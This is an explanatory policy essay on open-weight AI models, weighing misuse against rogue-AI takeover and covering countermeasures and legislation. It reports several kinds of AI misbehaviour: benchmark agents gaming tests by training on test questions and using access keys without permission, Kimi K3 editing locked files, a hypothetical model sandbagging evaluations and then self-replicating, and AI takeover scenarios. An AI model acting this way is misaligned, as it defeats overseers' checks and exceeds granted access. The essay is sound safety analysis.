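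The 2015 essay makes the mistake he describes. Adding a zero turned out to be roughly the right idea, but each zero requires very expensive hardware. Dr. Amoral can still download any published model, but he needs several data centres to do much with it. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) adds that large models keep getting more expensive to train and almost certainly lose money for the companies that publish them. It also predicts that a Chinese company whose models overtook Claude and GPT would stop publishing them. If so, the world's strongest model will rarely be open.

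Alexander still considers takeover the danger that most needs action in advance, but he has changed his mind about how much openness contributes to it.

### Can people improve a model they have downloaded?

Alexander's footnote goes too far, because at least one company has improved a downloaded model a great deal. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, built its model Composer 2 from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, says Cursor first trained Kimi further on code-heavy text, then used reinforcement learning in a close imitation of its product. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the resulting model scored at frontier levels on public tests of software engineering.

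But Cursor needed a lot of hardware to do this. One of its vice presidents said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Cursor therefore used about three times as much as Moonshot. In *Composer 2.5*, the company announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total computing power. Kimi's weights gave Cursor a head start, but it needed access to one of the world's largest data centres to train this larger model.

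AI agents might eventually do this kind of work cheaply. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents four small models that had been through only the first phase of training. For each model and each of seven tests, an agent had ten hours on one processor to raise the score by any method. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported new results on the same tasks from a system in which several agents propose changes, try them one at a time and record what worked.

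| Who did the later training | Date | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | | 7.5 |
| Agent using GLM-5 (open) | March 2026 | 13.9 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 (closed), the best at the time | March 2026 | 23.2 |
| Agent using GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | November 2026 | 36.2 |
| TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 (open) | November 2026 | 39.0 |
| The models' own developers | | 51.1 |

In eight months, agents running on open models closed about two-thirds of the gap between GLM-5's score and the developers'. They are still catching up with what companies had already achieved on small models, which is far from building a better model than anyone has. On narrow tasks, though, they sometimes outperform the companies. In March, an agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Rank and colleagues estimate that the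 processor time for such a run costs no more than about $30.

More accurately, people can improve a downloaded model at particular tasks but can't use it to become a frontier laboratory. This makes Alexander's ranking of the two dangers more convincing, because a criminal usually needs only one ability, and cheap fine-tuning improves narrow abilities most.

One exception is that the ability to rent servers, earn money and avoid detection is also fairly narrow, so somebody could train a model for it. A model that can train other models might even do this training itself. Rank and colleagues found that some of their agents trained on the test questions, and others used access keys they had come across to generate data without permission. An agent that behaves this way could cause trouble if left to do research unsupervised.

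### How much computing power does the harm need?

Misuse can also require much less hardware than a takeover. A terrorist who wants advice on growing a virus needs only one copy of an AI, while *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how humans might lose control during an "intelligence recursion" in which 10,000 copies do research at a hundred times human speed. The paper compares AI chips to enriched uranium, because both are hard to make and governments can keep track of them.

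Rank and colleagues estimate that an H100 processor costs $2.50 to $3 an hour to rent. The table uses the higher price and one processor per copy, which is enough to run gpt-oss-120b.

| Use | Copies | Rent per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advising one terrorist | 1 | $2,200 |
| The research workforce in *Superintelligence Strategy* | 10,000 | $22 million |
| Agent-4 in *AI 2027* | 300,000 | $660 million |

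The real costs could be quite different, since the best models each need several processors and one machine can serve many users at once. But a terrorist would still spend very little by comparison. For somebody planning a biological attack, a published model could supply much of the expertise they lack, though they would still have to find materials and a laboratory. An AI planning to take over the world would get its weights from publication but would still lack nearly everything else it needed.

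Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing a model able to help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than letting a rival superpower steal it, because terrorists are much more likely to use such weapons. They propose an international ban on publishing models that match expert virologists. Recent tests suggest that published models' safeguards would do little to stop attackers. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) reports that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 leading models. About a third of the answers would have given an attacker practical help, and open models without their safety controls complied with almost every request. Useful answers don't guarantee that an attack will succeed, but they remove one reason it might fail.

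Misuse can be expensive, however. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has objected that people who fear open models with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos forget the hardware and software needed to use those skills effectively, according to 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*. This should be more reassuring about petty criminals than about organised gangs or governments, and it will become less reassuring with time. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects open models on consumer hardware to eventually pose the risks that frontier models pose today, unless somebody intervenes.

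*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, itself raises a more serious objection to the comparison. It warns that one person could cause a loss of control by releasing a single capable agent without safeguards. In its example, the agent hacks household and factory robots, uses them to spread engineered diseases, and then rebuilds the world's infrastructure under its own control at its leisure. If one copy can tell a terrorist how to make a pathogen, it can presumably work out how to make one for its own use.

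The agent would still need robots good enough to replace human workers, because it would otherwise lose its electricity soon after the people who generate it died. An agent that didn't care about surviving wouldn't have this problem. The hardware argument is therefore strong for an AI that wants to rule the world, but much weaker for one that somebody has told to destroy it. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* considers only the first kind of danger in its brief discussion of rogue open models. It argues that these models wouldn't gain much power by spreading across the internet, and that AIs working inside influential institutions are a bigger concern.

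### Could open models make a takeover less likely?

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate OpenAI's July incident, goes further than Alexander. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), he argues that openness can increase deaths from misuse while reducing the risk of takeover.

He estimates that publishing models that could help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of this comes from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. He puts COVID deaths at 30 million and thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths a year, so his total depends on a larger increase, worse pandemics or both.

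Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits of open models probably outweigh the deaths from misuse. Open models allow outside researchers to study alignment, and they show the public what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at around 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk could save more lives than are lost to misuse. He calls the deaths a large "tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit and refuses to campaign for open releases, but he advises people who are mainly worried about takeover not to campaign against them.

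One reader replied that safety researchers had hardly used the weights of the full DeepSeek R1 and mostly worked with much smaller models. Casper and colleagues are more positive about R1's value to research, but if the reader is right, companies could provide most of that benefit by publishing small models and withholding large ones. Another reader described how openness could still lead to extinction if a dangerous model deliberately does badly on its developer's tests, the developer publishes it, and it starts copying itself.

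Greenblatt expects publishing model weights to become harmful once models can replicate on their own or make AI algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast. Beyond either threshold, openness would increase the risks of both misuse and misalignment.

### Will misuse give a warning in time?

Alexander combines his ranking with a political theory that people hate making sacrifices to prevent a disaster but will accept almost any restriction once a small disaster has happened. He concludes that campaigners should demand action in advance only where waiting for the first disaster would be fatal. In his view, waiting would be fatal with a superintelligent AI, because it would hide its intentions until it could win. But he expects that if criminals used open models to hack people, they would cause billions of dollars of damage, and governments would then ban open weights long before the internet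 collapsed.

He expects something similar with biological weapons. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier, and he predicts that the government will panic when someone kills two people with anthrax instead of one.

An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) also warns that a major terrorist attack using AI could lead to heavy-handed rules, including limits on distributing models. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) reports that AI developers and government testing institutes now consider such an attack a credible concern.

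But one of Alexander's own examples weakens the contrast between misuse and takeover. He mentions the attack on Hugging Face, along with 9/11 and COVID, as an event that made people react. That attack was an early, visible warning about loss of control, and it came from a closed model. The programmer who blogs as antirez expects the first serious AI incident to happen the same way, inside a leading company during testing.

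The median is also a poor guide to biological attacks, because nearly all the expected deaths come from rare disasters. The average number of deaths could rise sharply even if most attacks still killed nobody.

### What a late ban leaves behind

Another problem with Alexander's plan is that a ban stops new releases but can't recall the models that made it necessary. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after publication, though only at the right points in the supply chain. But if the first attack kills two people, the next attacker can still use the same model, and later elicitation could make it more dangerous than it was on the day of the ban.

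The plan can therefore work only if the models already public on that day are safe enough to remain public. Alexander's strongest argument against his own view is that they might not be. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress is so fast, that there may be no attempt while AI's help is still modest, and the first AI-assisted attack could then be a catastrophe.

To illustrate when this would happen, suppose published models make attacks twice as deadly today, and this multiplier doubles at regular intervals. It would reach a thousand after about nine more doublings. Suppose also that AI-assisted attacks happen at random, once a year on average, and that governments need six months after the first attack to ban new releases.

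| Time in which the multiplier doubles | Time until it reaches 1,000 | Chance that the ban comes too late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 9 years | Less than 0.1% |
| 5 months | 45 months | 4% |
| 2 months | 18 months | 37% |
| 1 month | 9 months | 78% |

Even a ban that comes in time may leave dangerous models in use. The multiplier will have reached about 24 by the time the ban takes effect if it doubles every five months and the first attack happens after a year. Anyone who downloaded the latest model could keep using it for attacks about 24 times as deadly as those without AI.

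The jump could also come from more people being able to attack, even if no attack became deadlier. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecast written before late 2025, estimated that AI could already help experts acquire and use biological weapons and would be able to help novices by the end of that year. Novices far outnumber experts, and a few months is very little time to notice that AI can help experts and pass a law before it can help novices.

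Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, so a warning should come sooner. In the bottom row of the example, ten attacks a year instead of one would cut the chance of a late ban from 78% to 8%. But Greenblatt fears that publicity about early attacks could inspire imitators, as he thinks it does with mass shootings in the United States. A disaster that leads a government to act could then also prompt attacks by people who already have the model.

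Alexander also expects hacking to alarm governments even if no biological attack happens first. This may be the best hope for his plan, because a ban prompted by hacking could come while published models were still of little use for biological weapons. But by December 2026, GLM-5.3 had been available for months to anyone who wanted to build software exploits, and the United States still hadn't banned open weights.

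## What can still be done once the weights are out?

Nobody can recall a published model, but companies and governments can still make it harder to find, run or hide. How much this helps depends partly on who has the copies. Most people running a misaligned model would replace it if they knew it was misaligned, but a criminal would want to keep a dangerous one.

| Measure | Against misuse | Against a misaligned model | What gets past it |
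| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosting sites remove the files | Stops casual users | Stops most new users | Saved and re-uploaded copies |
| The developer posts a corrected version | Hardly helps | Works if users hear about it and switch | Neglected software, and copies with no owner |
| Cloud companies refuse to run the model | Works for large models | Works for large models | Private hardware and disguised copies |
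| Cloud companies check customers' identities | Deters some people | Works if no human is helping the model | Stolen identities and middlemen |
| Investigators trace copies | Helps find culprits afterwards | Helps warn owners | Heavily altered copies |
| Governments shut down networks or hardware | Far too costly | Might work as a last resort | Files stored offline |

UK AISI notes that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, and suggests that developers replace a harmful model with a safer version to make it obsolete sooner. If the new version is also faster or more capable, people may switch even if they don't care about the old one's flaws. But a safer version can't help with an AI agent that is already running without an owner, because nobody is there to install it.

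Cloud companies can act without a user's agreement, but they need to know what the user is running. They could compare the user's files with the published weights, but changing a single weight would make an exact comparison fail. Tse and colleagues describe methods for identifying the base model a variant came from and for detecting a watermark hidden in the weights. Skilled users can defeat both with some effort, and a cloud company can't apply either to files it can't read.

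Identity checks strict enough to notice someone renting the single processor that gpt-oss-120b needs would also cover a huge number of other customers, including many ordinary businesses. Somebody who wants to set a model loose can pass these checks by signing up in their own name. The checks are more useful against an AI acting alone, since models in the RepliBench tests had trouble passing them.

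Tracing would matter most after an attack. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants acted as senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. If the agents ran on an open model, identifying the model would only narrow the suspects to everyone who had a copy. A government might then blame the country where the model was made for an attack by a copy that an unrelated person had lost control of.

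### If a rogue AI is already spreading

The most drastic options are for an AI that has spread around the world, can survive without human maintenance and threatens people on a catastrophic scale. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

A nuclear power could detonate weapons high above the ground to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, many computers might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold. The explosions could also destroy power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers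 might mistake them for a first strike and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. One target is the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use. Of the 12 organisations that run its root servers, nine have their headquarters in the United States and the rest are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Even if these organisations switched off their servers, saved records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses directly.

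Governments could also cut physical connections. They could probably disrupt most internet traffic by disabling key groups of undersea cables and the 10 to 20 most important exchange points, where networks connect to one another. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links. A shutdown would also disrupt banking, public safety and other essential services. It would contain the AI but not remove it, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet.

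The third option is to fight the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Vermeer considers this the most likely of the three options to work, although it is highly speculative. The hunter could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to run on whatever hardware it could find. But a hunter with enough freedom to win might itself escape human control.

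Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan joint responses before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one. If the rogue AI came from an open model, anyone who had stored the weights offline could start it again afterwards. Hunting down the rogue copies would also require distinguishing them from identical copies in ordinary use, or deleting them all.

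### Protection before release

A developer has to take most precautions before it publishes the weights, because the measures available afterwards are weak. It can offer the model on its own servers first, then share the weights with vetted researchers, and publish them only if nothing alarming is found. This helps with misalignment as well as misuse, because real use can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for.

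The hosted stage has to be long enough to reveal faults, though. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, the developer needs about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and somebody then has to recognise it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after making the model available, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's after 12 days. Either period would have been long enough to notice GPT-4o's flattery, but OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand the rule-breaking that its staff first noticed in May 2026.

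In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), UK AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford measured how well a model resists malicious fine-tuning when its developer has filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The paper reports that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text related to biological threats. Filtering was more than ten times as effective as defences added after training, and the filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks.

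Moonshot's results with Kimi K3.1 Pro were more modest. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which reduced its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology, because a model that writes programs well can work out a lot about breaking them. Tse and colleagues also note that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities.

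Filtering removes knowledge that people could misuse, but it doesn't remove unwanted aims. Kimi K3 sometimes broke a rule against changing locked files because it was trying to finish the user's task. Removing texts about hacking or viruses would not address that tendency, which may come from training that rewarded finished tasks. Filtering can still limit the damage, since a misaligned model is less dangerous if it knows little about viruses. But such a model would mostly need ordinary skills to earn money and rent servers, and no developer wants to remove those.

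Another approach is to make safeguards resist tampering, ideally so well that removing them would take almost as much work as retraining the model. According to UK AISI, the methods that existed in August 2025 were about as easy to undo as ordinary safety training. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still described tamper resistance as unsolved, and warned that the usual tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. If tamper resistance worked, it might also prevent ordinary fine-tuning from accidentally making a model misaligned. But if the model already had a hidden fault, that resistance might stop other people from training the fault away.

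Developers may eventually be able to confine dangerous knowledge to a separate part of a model and remove that part before releasing the weights. Anthropic, which has worked on this approach with the company AE Studio, considers it promising. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated it only at small scale.

### How much margin does an open model need?

In their framework, Tse and colleagues ask developers to leave a wider safety margin when they publish weights. The limits come from a companion framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, in which "red lines" mark unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" give early warning of them. Hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control each have their own lines.

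A developer applies these lines more strictly to an open model. It judges the model after malicious fine-tuning instead of as released, and it sets each line at a lower level of ability than it would for a closed model. How much lower depends on where people might run the model, who might cause harm with it, and how well society could cope. The framework has no formula for this and recommends an overall judgement.

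The developer then puts the model in one of three zones. It can publish a green model with ordinary precautions, even if people might remove the model's safeguards. A yellow model needs a restricted or gradual release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer doesn't publish it before reassessing it. A developer that discovers a published model belongs in the red zone has to rely on hosting sites and others to limit the harm.

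So a developer following the framework should withhold a model that crosses a red line for loss of control. This fits poorly with Tse and colleagues' decision to leave loss of control off their list of risks. If being unable to monitor or recall a released model justifies a wider margin, it could also make loss of control more likely.

A safety margin is also easier to set for a model's abilities than for its aims. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the Shanghai laboratory's tests in February, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The tests have covered self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research. If a model can complete some of the steps needed to copy itself, a developer can decide to stop well short of the red line. The developer can't leave a similar margin for latent misalignment, because it doesn't know how much misalignment the model has.

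### Laws that require an off switch

A law that requires developers to be able to shut down their models effectively bans open release if it covers copies held by other people, because no developer can shut those down after publishing the weights. If the law covers only the developer's own copies, it does nothing about the others.

California faced this choice with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down fully. Early versions of the bill covered all copies and derivatives, and open-source developers feared they would be responsible for copies they couldn't reach. An amendment limited the duty to models under the developer's control. The bill still addressed some other copies indirectly, by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's models. This applied only to customers who used enough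 computing power to train a very large model, so it would have missed somebody renting a few processors.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. California has since passed a narrower law without the shutdown requirement. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws now in place in California, New York and Illinois as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

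The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require companies to be able to stop a model, cut off users' access to it and suspend individual accounts. It would apply to companies that sell access to AI systems through a hosted service or programming interface, if they earn at least $500 million a year from those systems and the systems took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop.

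The bill is aimed mainly at loss of control. The government could issue an emergency order if, for example, a model interfered with its own shutdown, hid its actions from monitoring, or got hold of its own weights without permission. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. Under the bill, officials would also consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down or returning to an earlier version. The government lacked these options when it acted against Fable 5.

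Incidents during "structured testing" don't count. People could disagree about whether that excludes a case like OpenAI's in July, when agents left a test and attacked a real company.

Lieu said in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them "a difficult problem" because people can take the weights and change them however they like, but he left open whether such models might later be included in an alert system. The bill does seem to cover a large cloud company that earns enough from hosting someone else's open model, since its definition depends on who sells access, not who published the weights. The government could then order that company to stop running the model, but it could not order everyone who had downloaded the model to do the same.

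Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The Act defines recalling an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return or disabling, so a developer that made a serious attempt might satisfy the law even if many copies survived. National authorities can also act against businesses that use a dangerous system in the EU, whoever published the model. That could include a bank or hospital running a misaligned model, but probably not a criminal running one at home.

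Three more bills were before the US Congress in December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions.

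Approval before release is the most useful of these powers for open models, because the government can still prevent publication at that point. Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful, but it can't stop the copies after something has gone wrong. An American approval requirement wouldn't bind a Chinese company publishing from China.

### Could governments stop Chinese releases?

Both the American and Chinese governments have considered limits on open models. In July, Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that Beijing was weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open weights. The United States considered sanctions against Chinese developers. Its main complaint was commercial. A White House official had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's best models, a practice called distillation, according to SiliconANGLE's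 *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

If Beijing restricted exports for its own reasons, it could do more to prevent new Chinese releases than any American law. Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews will be ineffective unless governments also restrict models that fail, but it acknowledges the common objection that weights spread worldwide within minutes. An American ban on using released weights would mostly stop law-abiding companies and researchers.

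A ban on using a released model would be a poor response to misuse, since terrorists would ignore it. It might work better against misalignment, because law-abiding companies could be running many of the dangerous copies. If evaluators found that a popular model sabotaged its users' work, a legal order to stop using it would apply even to businesses that had ignored the developer's warning. An order against one model would also be easier to defend than a ban on every Chinese model.

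### The case against restrictions

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of 24 July, concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but it opposes a ban. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many independent teams will find and fix more flaws than a few companies would. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also supports keeping a mix of open and closed models so defensive tools can spread widely, and calls for ending export controls that fail to achieve their aims.

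Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2 after the July attack, which supports the argument that open weights help defenders. But GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into attacks, which shows that openness can help attackers too. The letter discusses cyberattacks but contains nothing specific about AI systems acting on their own, so its case mostly addresses fears about misuse.

The letter also appeals to sovereignty, meaning an organisation's or country's control over the technology it depends on. This matters even more outside the United States, where customers lost Fable 5 within hours because of an American order. The US government could not have taken away a model they had already downloaded. But a country that wants this protection has to accept that nobody can recall the model even when there is a good reason to.

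Free speech is another obstacle in the United States. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about publishing encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Opponents of restrictions can argue that publishing weights deserves the same protection. The comparison is imperfect because people can't read a file of weights the way they can read source code. Even if the protection applied, a court might accept a restriction on models that had failed a safety test more readily than a ban on publishing any weights. Just Security similarly recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risks, and argues that export controls on open models would be porous.

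Anthropic did not sign the letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the industry's most prominent holdout. Amodei responded that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and that the company had never advocated a ban. He thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping anyone dangerous. Anthropic instead supports tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

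Amodei disagrees with the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders. He worries that a capable model could quickly help somebody turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He also accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and so would have to include China. He thinks this may be possible because China has its own reasons to prevent biological attacks.

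The tests he wants would cover alignment as well as hacking and biology, but a misaligned model could still pass them, and its developer could then publish the weights with official approval. Regulators could reduce that risk by requiring developers to offer each model only as a hosted service for a long period before publishing its weights, though this would delay every safe model too.
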